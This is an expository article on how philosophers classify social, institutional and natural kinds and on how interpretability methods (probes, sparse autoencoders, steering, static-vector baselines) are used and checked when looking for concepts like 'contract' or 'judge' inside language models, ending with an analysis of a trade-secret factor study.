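# Empirical evidence on how language models represent social and institutional concepts

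## What social kinds, institutional facts and natural kinds are

Language models are computer programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In the process, they learn to use words such as *contract*, *judge*, *woman* and *fair*. Unlike gold or rivers, the things these words refer to exist, or have the form they have, because of what people do. Researchers have started to look for such concepts inside models. They try to find where a concept appears in a model's computation, change the computation there to see whether the output changes accordingly, and compare models to see whether separate training runs lead to similar arrangements of concepts. Whether agreement between models is evidence that a social category is a natural kind, meaning a real division in the world, depends a good deal on what natural kinds are.

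According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Ontology*, the Sophists of fifth-century Greece contrasted nature (*phusis*) with custom, law and convention (*nomos*), and argued about where justice comes from. Modern philosophers draw finer distinctions, because money, recessions and presidents do not all depend on people in the same way.

### Institutional facts

A brute fact holds whatever anyone thinks about it, such as the fact that a twenty-euro note can burn. An institutional fact, such as the fact that the note is money, holds only because people collectively accept it. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, the American philosopher John Searle explains the difference through the functions things perform. A pocket knife cuts because of its physical structure. Nothing in a banknote's physical structure makes it money, so people can pay with it only while they recognise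 it as having a certain status. Searle calls this kind of function a status function. People can have status functions too, as presidents and professors do.

A status usually comes from a rule of the form "X counts as Y in context C". For a twenty-euro note, X is a piece of paper issued by a central bank, Y is the status of being twenty euros, and C is the euro area. Searle calls such rules constitutive because they create the activity they govern. For example, nobody could put a king in check before chess had rules, whereas speed limits regulate driving, which people did before the limits existed.

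The formula can account for something like marriage because it can be applied repeatedly, though Searle concedes that the worry that it is too simple has force. Certain noises count as an English sentence, uttering certain sentences counts as making a promise, a certain sort of promise counts as entering a contract, and a certain sort of contract counts as getting married. The Y term at each step becomes the X term at the next. Every institutional fact is also connected to others. For example, when an employer pays a salary into a bank account and part of it goes to the state in tax, the employer, salary, account and tax are all status functions.

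Statuses matter because of the rights and duties they carry, which Searle calls deontic powers. Whoever holds a banknote may settle a debt with it. Spouses typically have duties of support and rights over property and inheritance. *Legal Facts and Dependence on Representations* gives the example of Swedish citizenship, which brings the right to vote in Swedish elections. On Searle's account, these powers work by giving people reasons to act that do not depend on what they want. Someone who has promised to give a lecture has a reason to get up in the morning even if they would rather stay in bed.

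Searle also claims that every institutional fact begins with a representation that makes something so by representing it as so, as when a chairman says that the meeting is adjourned. The representation is often tacit. A group can make Sally its boss, for example, just by refusing to decide anything without her. Once the fact exists, Searle thinks, further representations keep it in existence. Some institutional facts consist of little more than representations. Most money today is a record in a bank's computer, with no paper for the status to attach to, and a corporation has no physical body. On Searle's account, then, a tribe could have language without money or government, but not the reverse.

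If that is right, text relates to money differently than it does to gold. A geology textbook only describes gold, whereas statutes, contracts and marriage registers help to maintain property and marriage, and language models learn from many such texts. *The Participation Game* (Kennedy and Phillips, 2023) goes further and argues that AI systems could come to take part in making social categories, as people do when they argue over what counts as what. Even so, a model may not distinguish a status from a set of words that often occur together. There is also little research on how people represent institutional objects to compare models with. *Money on My Mind* (2025), a psychological study of how people represent money, describes such objects, including banknotes and bank accounts, as under-researched in psychology.

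### Recessions, money and presidents

Searle's account fits banknotes well but recessions badly, because an economy can be in recession even when nobody in it has the idea of a recession. The philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi takes this point from Amie Thomasson (2003). Social kinds are categories whose existence or nature depends on social practice. In *Three Kinds of Social Kinds* (2015), Khalidi sorts them by asking two questions about each.

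| Examples | Must people have the concept for the kind to exist? | Must someone regard each instance as an instance? |
|---|---|---|
| recession, racism | no | no |
| money, war | yes | no |
| prime minister, permanent resident | yes | yes |

Racism depends on people having attitudes about other groups, but it can exist without anyone having the concept *racism*. Money requires a practice in which people think of things as money, but no one has to think about a particular banknote for it to be money. A banknote that falls from the printing press through a crack in the floorboards is still money. For someone to be a president or prime minister, the office must exist and an official act must place that particular person in it.

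Khalidi and Searle disagree about how to classify some cases. Searle imagines a cocktail party in Paris that gets so out of hand that more people die than at the Battle of Austerlitz. He maintains that it is still a party, because part of being a war is being thought of as one. Khalidi doubts this, arguing that a bystander or judge could correctly conclude that the guests had been in a brawl, whatever the guests said, and that a border skirmish could drag on until it became a war without either side calling it one. Casualties, troop numbers and duration help determine whether a conflict is a war. Khalidi concludes that money and war are partly causal in nature, so people can be wrong about instances of them.

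There is much less room for error about permanent residents. If an official grants the status in the mistaken belief that an applicant has a clean record, the applicant usually still has it. Thomasson argues more generally that people are partly protected from ignorance and error about their own institutional kinds, but not about chemical ones. This difference matters for a system that learns from what people write, because what a legal community writes about permanent residence helps settle what permanent residence is, whereas everything written about recessions could be mistaken in some respect.

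### Natural kinds

Philosophers call a category projectable when findings about some members support conclusions about the rest. Natural kinds are the categories that are projectable because of something about the world. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Natural Kinds* contrasts *water*, *dog* and *hurricane* with *round and green things*. A person who examines a few dogs learns something about dogs in general, but examining a few round green things reveals little about the others beyond their shape and color.

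An older account of that reason appeals to essences. A kind has an essence if all and only its members share some property, or set of properties, that makes them what they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) gives the stock example of gold, the element with atomic number 79. A metal that looked just like gold but had a different atomic number would not be gold. The same holds for isotopes. Khalidi's example is lithium-7, whose atomic number of 3 and mass number of 7 bring with them a characteristic density, melting point and conductivity, so one sample is a good guide to others.

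The essence account does not fit biological species well. No sequence of genes belongs to all and only the fruit flies of the species *Drosophila melanogaster*, and species change over time, yet biologists make good predictions about fruit flies. The American philosopher Richard Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, proposed that many natural kinds are homeostatic property clusters. Such a kind consists of a set of properties that often occur together and the mechanisms that bring them together. No single property has to be present in every member. In a sexually reproducing species, interbreeding keeps spreading the same genes through the population, and a shared way of life selects against animals that differ too much from the rest. Fruit flies with odd wings, for example, tend not to leave many descendants. Where these mechanisms work imperfectly,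 there will be borderline cases. Boyd thinks a definition that eliminated the borderline cases would misdescribe the species, because new species arise through intermediate populations.

Many philosophers now treat "natural kind" and "homeostatic property cluster" as the same thing. Magnus, in *NK≠HPC*, argues that this popular view differs from Boyd's own, and Boyd's 1991 text does describe clusters as the form of an important family of natural kinds. Philosophers also disagree about the mechanisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Carl Craver's objection that the boundaries between mechanisms are partly a matter of convention. It also reports Matthew Slater's proposal to drop the mechanisms and require only that the cluster be stable enough to reason with.

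### Whether a judge can belong to a natural kind

An essence account like the one for gold is unlikely to work for social categories, since nothing inside a judge's body makes that person a judge. The cluster account fits them better. Someone who learns that a stranger is a judge can guess that the stranger has a law degree, was formally appointed, wears a robe in court, can pass sentence, and probably talks guardedly about pending cases. Institutions hold these properties together. Law schools put nearly all the candidates through similar training, appointing bodies prefer people with a certain reputation, and higher courts overturn rulings that stray too far from what other judges do.

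*Real Kinds in Real Time* makes this case for military drone operators, who switch between combat and civilian life every day and have high rates of exhaustion, cynicism and burnout. They resemble one another because they have been shaped by the same training and unusual workplace. Someone who didn't recognise the category would know less about the world.

Khalidi and Boyd both answer the objection that social kinds depend on human minds, unlike the natural groupings that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts with those reflecting human interests and actions. Khalidi calls mind-dependence a red herring. Tigers are a kind even though they depend on there being life, and dogs and polyethylene are real even though they exist because of human choices. Boyd replies that classifying people can change them, sometimes a great deal, but does so through the ordinary causes that science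 studies, as wages and laws do.

Khalidi has a different reason for denying that some social kinds are natural kinds. Suppose a legislature required permanent residents to be able to swim 100 metres underwater. All permanent residents would then be strong swimmers, but sociologists would have no need to investigate why, because the legislature created the link. Finding that most permanent residents live in cities, however, would be a discovery. Khalidi therefore denies that prime ministers and permanent residents are natural kinds so far as rules fix their properties, but allows that such a category can pick up causal regularities after its creation and perhaps become a natural kind that way. A category can also have such regularities before it becomes a formal status. Athens had resident foreigners, the metics, who traded and fought but probably did not own land, before the constitution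 of 508/7 BCE gave them a formal status.

By this test the judge is a mixed case, because the power to pass sentence is set by statute, while the guarded manner is something an observer could discover. Boyd reaches a similar verdict on legal marriage in New York State. Its definition involves consent, a psychological notion with explanatory value, but also fairly arbitrary matters such as who counts as properly ordained clergy. Boyd is the more permissive of the two, however, and would apply the theory of natural kinds to any category to the extent that people use it to explain and predict. The gene is at one end of this range and the fish fork is at the other. The text used to train a model mentions the statutory and discovered properties of judges in the same sentences, so a distinct internal cluster for *judge* would not by itself show which sort of link had produced it.

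A separate worry is how long the regularities last. Tsou, in *Social Construction, HPC Kinds, and the Projectability of Human Categories*, discusses Ron Mallon's proposal that an entrenched social role can be the mechanism that holds a cluster of properties together. People broadcast beliefs about the role, others act on those beliefs, institutions build around them, and the properties come to occur together. Tsou accepts that inferences from such categories can be reliable for a time. For example, teachers are less likely than other people to go to prison, though this does not follow from the definition of a teacher. But the mechanisms shift as society does, and Tsou holds that only categories with some biological basis, such as schizophrenia, support inferences that stay reliable over long periods. This seems right, but a language model can still learn regularities that last only a few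 decades.

### Gender and morality

Gender does not fit fully into any one of these categories. An entry for sex in a civil register is like permanent residence in that an official has to make it. Expectations about dress, work and childcare form a social role. Bodily traits form a separate cluster, whose mechanisms do not depend on anyone's acceptance. Philosophers disagree about which of these the word *woman* refers to, and ordinary text shifts between them. On Mallon's account, as Tsou reports it, gender is a covert role, one that people take to be a biological fact although social practice sustains it. People who use money, by contrast, can usually see on reflection that it depends on acceptance. If Mallon is right, the beliefs that sustain gender roles are mistaken about the nature of those roles, so Thomasson's protection from error does not apply. Gender is even harder to define because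 of what the philosopher Ian Hacking calls looping effects, in which people change in response to how others classify them.

Moral categories raise a different difficulty, because acceptance does not obviously make anything fair. Pieces of paper are money in a country if everyone there treats them as money, but if everyone there treated slavery as fair, most people elsewhere would say the whole country was wrong. Some moral notions still have an institutional side. Searle counts human rights as status functions in which being human is the Y term, the status that carries the rights. He adds that justifying human rights, unlike justifying a banknote, takes a theory of human nature and a view about what is valuable. Khalidi's table lists racism as a social kind that exists whether or not anyone has the concept, but to call something racist is also to condemn it. Boyd first put forward the cluster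 account in a defence of moral realism, the view that there are moral truths independent of anyone's opinion, so for him *good* could be a natural kind in much the way that a species is. People who think that moral words mainly express approval or disapproval would deny that there is any such kind.

### Models, layers, activations and directions

A language model is a mathematical function with adjustable values, often billions of them, which training tunes to predict the next word or word fragment. The model turns each fragment of its input into a list of numbers, commonly several thousand, and passes the lists through a series of processing steps called layers. Each layer updates every list using the surrounding text, so the numbers for *court* in a sentence about tennis come to differ from those in a sentence about a trial. The list for a given piece of text at a given layer is called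 an activation. Kennedy and Phillips connect the use of such lists, or vectors, for word meanings with the linguist Zellig Harris's idea that the words around a word reveal its meaning. An activation *h* of *n* numbers is a point in a space of *n* dimensions, and a direction is a line through that space, specified by a second list *v* of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, *h*₁*v*₁ + *h*₂*v*₂ + … + *h*ₙ*v*ₙ, gives a single number for how far the activation lies along the direction (if *v* has length 1). The claim that authority is a direction in a model means that this number rises as the text moves from a clerk to a magistrate to a supreme court judge, even across sentences with little else in common. Researchers test such claims with a probe, a simple classifier that reads off the number, or by steering, which means shifting the activation along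 the direction and observing what the model writes.

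## How a concept is looked for inside a model

A study of how a model handles *contract* can support three claims, which people often confuse. The first is that the concept is decodable, meaning that a classifier can tell from the activations whether a passage describes a contract. The second is that changing the activations changes the model's behaviour, for example that pushing them in some direction makes the model write as if two parties had a deal. The third and most ambitious is that the model itself uses the concept, meaning that it answers questions about contracts correctly because of its internal representation of them.

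Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort interpretability claims using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The scheme distinguishes associations (does A go with B?), interventions (does changing A change B?) and counterfactuals (would this particular output have been different if A had been different?). Evidence of an association does not establish an effect, and an average effect does not show what would have happened in a single case. Their running example is a model refusing a harmful request. If a probe predicts refusals from one layer's activations, refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer may play no part in producing it, because something in an earlier layer could affect both the activations and the refusal.

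### A contract direction in two dimensions

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. Suppose a model produces these activations for six invented passages:

| Passages | Activations *h* | Scores 3*h*₁ + *h*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| describe a contract | (4, 3), (5, 2), (6, 4) | 15, 17, 22 |
| describe no contract | (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 1) | 5, 9, 10 |

The activations average (5, 3) for the contract passages and (2, 2) for the others. The difference-in-means direction is therefore *v* = (5, 3) − (2, 2) = (3, 1). The last column gives each activation's score along *v*. The point halfway between the averages, (3.5, 2.5), scores 13, which can serve as the cut-off. In all nine pairings of a contract passage with another passage, the contract passage scores higher, so the AUC is 1. A new passage, about two firms that met and signed nothing, has the activation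 (2, 1). It scores 7, below the cut-off, so the classifier correctly labels it "no contract".

A linear probe also computes a weighted sum, but it learns the weights from labelled examples. The usual version outputs a probability

*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)),

and training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until *p* is near 1 for contract passages and near 0 for the rest. With *w* = (3, 1) and *b* = −13, the new passage gets σ(−6), or about 0.002. Training could just as well have ended at *w* = (1, 0) and *b* = −3.5, which also separates the six passages perfectly. A high score therefore does not single out one direction as the model's own.

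Steering replaces the activation *h* with *h*′ = *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. With α = 1, the new passage's activation moves from (2, 1) to (5, 2), its score rises from 7 to 17, and the probe's probability rises to 0.98. The evidence about the model is whether it starts writing about the firms' obligations to each other when the later layers continue from (5, 2). The higher score and probability are not evidence, since adding *v* must raise the score along *v*.

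### What a probe can learn by itself

On a sheet of paper, a straight line can separate any three points that don't lie in a row, however they are labeled. In *d* dimensions, a flat boundary can do the same for *d* + 1 points. A researcher with 500 passages and 4,000 activation values for each can therefore expect a perfect fit on the training passages, even if a coin toss decided the labels. Perfect fits are common in practice. *RAPTOR* (2026) tested small training sets from six collections of text at 28 layers each, and a linear boundary made no training errors in 152 of the 168 cases.

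Only a probe's accuracy on new passages counts, and training on too few examples can lower it. In *Before the Choice* (2026), a probe reading activations of 5,376 numbers scored 0.39 on one check with about 218 training examples, 0.62 with about 421 and 0.75 with 852. From the first result alone, a researcher might have wrongly concluded that the activations lacked the information.

A probe can also do well on new text by learning the task itself, without relying on anything the model has worked out. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They trained probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so that *dog*, say, always had tag 17. Grammar doesn't predict these tags,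 so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with an extra hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The second probe was slightly more accurate on the real task, but it could have learned almost any labelling of the words, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes.

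Judging probes by selectivity rather than accuracy can also change which layer of a model seems to hold a property. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but those on the second were more selective (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because individual words are easier to identify from the first layer.

Control tasks have drawn criticism. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table, with nothing learned, solves them for every word in the training set. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the probes read a random model instead of a trained one, so the control score reflects the model as well as the probe. Belinkov's review of probing, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), notes that it is unclear how to extend control tasks from words to sentences.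 That last point matters most here, because whether a contract exists is a property of a whole passage.

For passages, researchers usually shuffle the labels and train the probe again. *To See or To Please* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, reports accuracy of at least 0.99 with real labels and about 0.48 with random ones, where guessing gives 0.5. When researchers report only their best layer, probes trained on shuffled labels can score above chance. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), such probes averaged an AUC of 0.488 over all layers, but the best layer in one case reached 0.622. Real labels gave 0.71 to 0.77, which is still higher, but by less than the average suggests. *Excess Separability* (2026) accounts for the choice of layer. For each shuffle, it takes the probe's accuracy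 at every layer, subtracts the accuracy that superficial features of the text achieve, and keeps the largest difference. It then compares the real result with the range of these differences.

Two further checks are easy to run. One is to compress the activations to fewer dimensions, as in *What are They Thinking?* (2026), which leaves the probe fewer weights to memorise with. If accuracy barely drops, it probably didn't depend on the probe's own capacity. The other is to run the probe on a randomised copy of the model. Belinkov reports that a probe can decode a good deal of information even from random features, so its accuracy on the randomised copy is a better baseline than zero.

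### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A probe needs a label for the concept before it can find anything. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its directions without labels, by rewriting each activation as

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ,

usually plus a constant. Each *d* is a learned direction, called a feature, and each *f* is how strongly that feature is active. There may be tens of thousands of features, with nearly all the strengths at zero for any one word. The hope is that single features will match single concepts, which the individual numbers in an activation generally do not.

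Researchers need labels to find out which feature goes with which concept. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, looked for 26 fact patterns that matter in trade-secret disputes, such as whether a competitor could work out the secret by taking the product apart. They averaged each feature's strength over a passage and used AUC to measure how well that average alone separated the training passages with a given pattern from those without it. They ranked features by how far their AUC was from 0.5, the chance level, because a feature that is reliably weaker when the pattern is present is as informative as one that is reliably stronger. Then they fitted a small classifier to the best one or the best five features and tested it on other passages. In the middle layers of three models, one feature gave an average AUC of about 0.95 and five gave about 0.99, compared with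 0.53 to 0.58 for five features picked at random. The random sets were easy to beat because they included inactive features, and a classifier that only counted words and word pairs was also nearly perfect.

A study that uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can report that a pattern sits at, say, feature 790 of layer 9. But that number applies only to that SAE, and a retrained one may have no such feature. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on different amounts of data from the same model and looked for one-to-one matches between their features and those of an SAE trained on 500 million tokens (words or word fragments). For one type of SAE on the model Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features had a strict match after training on 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Yet the accuracy of picking out a concept with a single feature stayed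 much the same. Earlier work that they summarise found that changing only the random starting point produced substantially different features, although the features spanned similar spaces.

A readout can still work after an SAE is retrained, even if the features behind it do not reappear. Zhang and Ashley checked stability in one model by resampling their passages and selecting features again, but this tests the choice of features within a fixed SAE. Anyone who claims that a model has a *contract* feature, rather than information about contracts, should be able to find that feature again in an independently trained SAE.

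### What static word vectors already contain

None of the shuffling tests can detect a probe that has learned words associated with a concept instead of the concept itself. If most contract passages contain *signed* and few others do, a probe can score well by detecting that word, and its accuracy will still drop to chance on shuffled labels, as a better probe's would. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review, therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the model encodes the property. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) uses a stronger design, with closely matched passages that lack the concept and new prompts for testing. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) also urge testing on data that differ from the training data in relevant ways, because high-dimensional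 activations contain many accidental correlations.

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested how far words alone can go by repeating the analyses behind four published findings with static word vectors in place of a language model's activations. A static vector is a fixed list of numbers for a word, computed from the words that tend to appear near it, so *sharp* has the same vector in *sharp pain* as in *sharp suit*. Barenholtz represented a name, sentence or story by the average of its words' vectors, which discards word order and involves no processing of context.

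| What the classifier reads | Measure | Static word vectors | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places | R² | 0.50–0.59 | 0.88–0.91 |
| Year of a historical figure's death | R² | 0.42–0.57 | 0.79–0.84 |
| Pain or a matched control | AUC | 0.85–0.88 | 0.91–1.00 |
| One of twelve emotions | AUC | 0.84–0.88 | no direct comparison |

R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for. A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

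The first two rows concern a well-known result by Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), who read the locations of places and the dates of people from the activations of Llama-2 models. They took this as evidence that the models learn more than superficial statistics. Barenholtz tested static word vectors on the same 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, and the vectors recovered about half the variation. The words that accounted for this were often mundane. For example, names of eastern places had vectors closer to British spellings such as *organising*, and names of western places had vectors closer to *ucla* and *anaheim*.

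The language models did much better, but mostly at sorting places and people into broad groups. Guessing the average position of each place's country would be enough to reach an R² of at least 0.96. Within countries, the predictions of Llama-2-7B correlated with true latitude at only 0.35 and with longitude at 0.23, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe, one of the sets of static vectors. No method ordered the historical figures well within centuries. When Barenholtz held out whole continents, every method did worse than guessing the average. When whole periods were held out, the language models did slightly better than the static vectors, with an R² of 0.19 for Llama-2-7B and negative values for the static vectors.

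Part of the remaining gap came from ambiguous names. A static vector for a Wikipedia article on one of several towns with the same name, for example, carries only that town's associations. Article vectors reached 0.79 on coordinates, level with the small language model Pythia-2.8B, and 0.80 on year of death, about level with Llama-2-7B. Llama-2-7B was still far more precise about places, with a median error of 758 km, compared with 2,448 km for the article vectors. The comparison favours the article vectors, because they already identify the right town and come from the same encyclopedia as the place names.

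The pain study compared sentences about physical, psychological and social pain with sentences about fear, other negative feelings and neutral events. Static vectors scored about halfway between a keyword classifier (0.73) and the language models. They were weak at distinguishing pain from intense positive experiences (0.66 to 0.71), which all 25 language models in the original study could do. For emotions, the original stories were not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories that another model had written under the same instruction never to name the emotion or use a direct synonym. Such stories can still contain related words, such as funeral vocabulary in a story about grief. Static vectors identified the right emotion out of twelve 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 11% for always choosing the most common one.

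These results undermine the inference from "a probe can read this, even for new items" to "the model has a map, a timeline or a concept". They also show that keyword checks and forbidden words are weak controls. But they don't show that language models lack such structure. The models beat the baseline on several tests, and the largest model Barenholtz tested was Llama-2-7B, which is now small and old. A static baseline also can't show what happens when someone changes the activations. Barenholtz makes the same reservations and proposes that every decoding study report the static baseline and the kind of advantage the model has over it.

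The word *judge* often appears near words for robes, courtrooms and sentences, which are among the properties that would make judges a kind on Boyd's account. The static-vector baseline may therefore capture a fair amount of this cluster, but it can't capture who has which status in a given case. "The buyer accepted before the offer lapsed" normally describes a contract and "the offer lapsed before the buyer accepted" does not, but the two contain the same words, so their averaged vectors are identical. A probe that sorts many such pairs correctly must be using information that depends on word order.

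### What steering adds and where it misleads

If shifting a model's activations along the *contract* direction makes it write about breach and damages, the direction has some effect on the output. A probe score cannot establish such an effect. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) cites such interventions as evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode concepts as directions or flat subspaces.

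Whether steering succeeds depends on the examples used to compute *v*. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) traces much of the variation in reliability to whether the differences between individual pairs point the same way. Pairing the six invented passages in order gives differences of (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 3), whose cosine similarity with *v* averages 0.90. Real pairs whose differences varied much more in direction would give a less reliable vector. Steering is also more reliable when the two groups overlap little along *v*. A failure to steer is harder to interpret because, according to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a concept can be present in the activations in a form that a difference in means does not carry through to the output.

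Strong steering also degrades the text. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) observes that the vector often has to be about as long as the activation it is added to, or longer. The sum may then be unlike anything the later layers normally receive. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), all 313 replies from the model Qwen3.5-27B passed a coherence check at strength 1, but only 63 did at strength 3 and 4 at strength 5. In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), the intended effect levelled off while repetition got sharply worse. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) found the same trade-off when using SAE features to steer a model towards different types of question. Ordinary benchmarks may not reveal the damage. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports losses of coherence that tests of knowledge and fluency did not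 predict. If a researcher only counts legal words, a garbled reply that keeps repeating *agreement* could easily be mistaken for a successful *contract* intervention.

Even clean steering doesn't identify a unique direction. Suppose the later layers of the two-number model ignore the second number. Then steering with (3, 1) has the same effect as steering with (3, −9) at every strength, although the two vectors are perpendicular. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives the general argument. For small changes, steering with a vector *v* at strength α shifts the output by roughly α*Jv*, where the matrix *J* describes how the output responds to each number in the activation. Any vector *v*₀ with *Jv*₀ = 0 can be added to *v* without changing the result, and large models have many such vectors.

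They also tested this on two models and five traits, including formality and politeness. Adding random perpendicular vectors of length 1 changed the measured trait by 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average, which is negligible by the usual threshold. Vectors from two different extraction methods had similar effects even though their cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. The experiments are less convincing than the algebra. A random vector of length 1 is a small change in a space of thousands of dimensions, and vectors that point in largely opposite directions may have similar effects only because neither has much effect. But the algebra alone shows that we can't conclude a vector is how the model represents contracts just because it steers the model towards them.

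### Whether the model uses the concept

A model can hold information that it doesn't rely on. Belinkov describes experiments in which researchers removed grammatical properties from a model's activations. Removing a property sometimes did little harm to the model's predictions, even when the property was easy to decode. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that disabling the parts of a model that fed only the probe's score made the score collapse but rarely changed the output. The probe's score stayed almost intact after disabling the parts that fed only the output, though the output changed every time.

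The philosopher Iwan Williams notes in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) that resemblances between a model's internal structure and the world are easy to find. Williams argues that a structure counts as a representation only if the model uses it, which requires that later processing be sensitive to the structure and that the model's success at its task depend on how well the structure matches the thing in question. Williams cites a study by Merullo and colleagues that provides evidence of such sensitivity. In that study, a vector taken from a prompt about Poland and Warsaw turned *China* into *Beijing* and *Somalia* into *Mogadishu* in other prompts, though it had no effect in 37% of cases.

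Success is the harder condition to apply because what counts as failure depends on the task. In Williams's example, Poland quietly moves its capital to Kraków. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about the capital but right about what people usually write. Williams uses the model's training to decide which standard applies. Predicting the next word rewards likely words, while later training on human ratings can reward correct answers. Being a capital is an institutional fact, so the same problem arises for other institutional concepts. A model may respond to how people talk about a status without responding to what confers it. Searle's formula, X counts as Y in context C, suggests testing this by keeping X fixed and changing the rule. A prompt could state that contracts in an invented country must be in writing and then describe a spoken agreement. If the reading for *contract*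 inside the model and the model's answers both change with the rule, word associations alone are a poor explanation.

### Controls for a study of a social concept

A study that claims to have found a social concept inside a model should do the following:

- Test on passages with new wording, settings and sources, including pairs that use the same words to describe different social facts.
- Report what word counts and static word vectors achieve on the same passages.
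- Repeat the whole procedure with shuffled labels, including the choice of the best layer or feature, and run it on a randomised copy of the model.
- State the number of training passages next to the number of dimensions, and show how accuracy changes with more passages.
- Compare steering with random directions of the same length, and report the coherence of the text at every strength.
- Look for any named SAE feature in a second, independently trained SAE.
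- Remove the direction and check that answers about the concept get worse while other answers do not.
- Change the rule that confers the status, and see whether the internal reading and the model's answers follow.

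## Legal categories, obligations and status

A firm keeps its customer list in a locked cabinet, and an employee considers selling a copy to a rival. The firm locked the cabinet, a legally relevant fact that would hold even if there were no courts. Trade secret is a legal status, which the list has only because the law gives it to information that meets certain conditions. The employee's duty not to disclose the list is a norm, a rule about what someone must, may or must not do.

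Ordinary text often mentions facts, legal status and duties together, because courts infer the status from the facts and the duty from the status. A passage about locked cabinets is likely to mention secrecy and duties too, so a probe trained to identify trade secrets can succeed by detecting mentions of locks. But a firm might lock up a list that anyone could copy from a public register, which would not make the list a trade secret. Or it might release one employee from the duty not to share a list that stays secret from everyone else. Research on how models represent legal concepts has concentrated on the facts and has rarely examined cases like these.

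### Twenty-six trade-secret factors

Zhang and Ashley took their 26 fact patterns, called factors, from CATO, an older AI system for reasoning about decided cases. Each factor favours either the plaintiff (for example, the defendant bribed an employee) or the defendant (for example, the plaintiff revealed the information in public).

Real cases mix many factors, so a language model wrote passages of two to four sentences about one factor at a time. A second model labelled each passage against all 26 definitions, and a third settled disagreements. This produced 6,992 passages with a factor and 901 without one. A human check of 220 passages matched the labels on 217. About half the passages were used for training and the rest for testing.

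Zhang and Ashley studied three small base models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B), reading their activations a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the layers.

| What the classifier reads | AUC on test passages, best layer for each factor |
|---|---|
| Full activations | 0.998–1.000 |
| One SAE feature | 0.86–1.00 |
| Five SAE features | at least 0.96 |
| Words and adjacent word pairs (no model) | near-perfect |

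They chose the best layer using the test passages, which slightly inflates the results. For single features, though, the best layer typically scored only about 0.01 higher than the next best.

The last row matters most, because it shows that a classifier with no language model behind it does about as well as the probes, which reach an AUC of 0.998. Two of the four sample passages that Zhang and Ashley print share a sentence, in which a company "kept the specifications on a shared drive with no access controls". The result therefore gives no reason to think that the models recognise a failure to protect information rather than phrases like *no access controls*. Zhang and Ashley acknowledge that their probes do not separate the factor from its wording. The result supports a more modest claim, that information about the wording survives into the middle of the network and that a few SAE features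 hold much of it. That compactness is hard to assess because they do not report how well the single best word or word pair would do.

Some features seem to track a topic, such as reverse engineering, more than a specific legal point. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same feature was the best single predictor of two factors, that someone could reverse-engineer the information and that the defendant did. The first factor bears on how secret the information was, and the second on whether the defendant obtained it fairly. Similarly, in each of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B, one feature was the best predictor both of information being available from public sources and of the plaintiff having disclosed it in a public forum.

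High AUCs can hide this kind of confusion. A classifier for actual reverse engineering has to reject passages about all the other factors, and only about one in 28 of those passages describes reverse engineering that was merely possible. If the classifier guessed on these but rejected all the others perfectly, its AUC would still be about 0.98. The full activations must do better than guessing, because an overall AUC of 0.998 requires an AUC above 0.9 on separating actual from possible reverse engineering. But this separation may again reflect wording, since *could* and *did* are different words.

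### How few of the factors are institutional

A rough sorting of the 26 factors shows how little of the catalogue concerns status at all.

| What the factor concerns | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| What someone did or failed to do | 13 | The defendant bribed an employee; the plaintiff took no security measures |
| What the information or product is like | 6 | Competitors knew the information; the two products were identical |
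| An agreement or a restriction | 6 | The defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement; the plaintiff waived confidentiality |
| Someone's knowledge of a restriction | 1 | The defendant knew that the information was confidential |

Only the six factors about agreements and restrictions directly describe institutional facts, although the bribery factor mentions an employee, and employment is itself a status. No factor is the status of being a trade secret or the duty not to disclose one.

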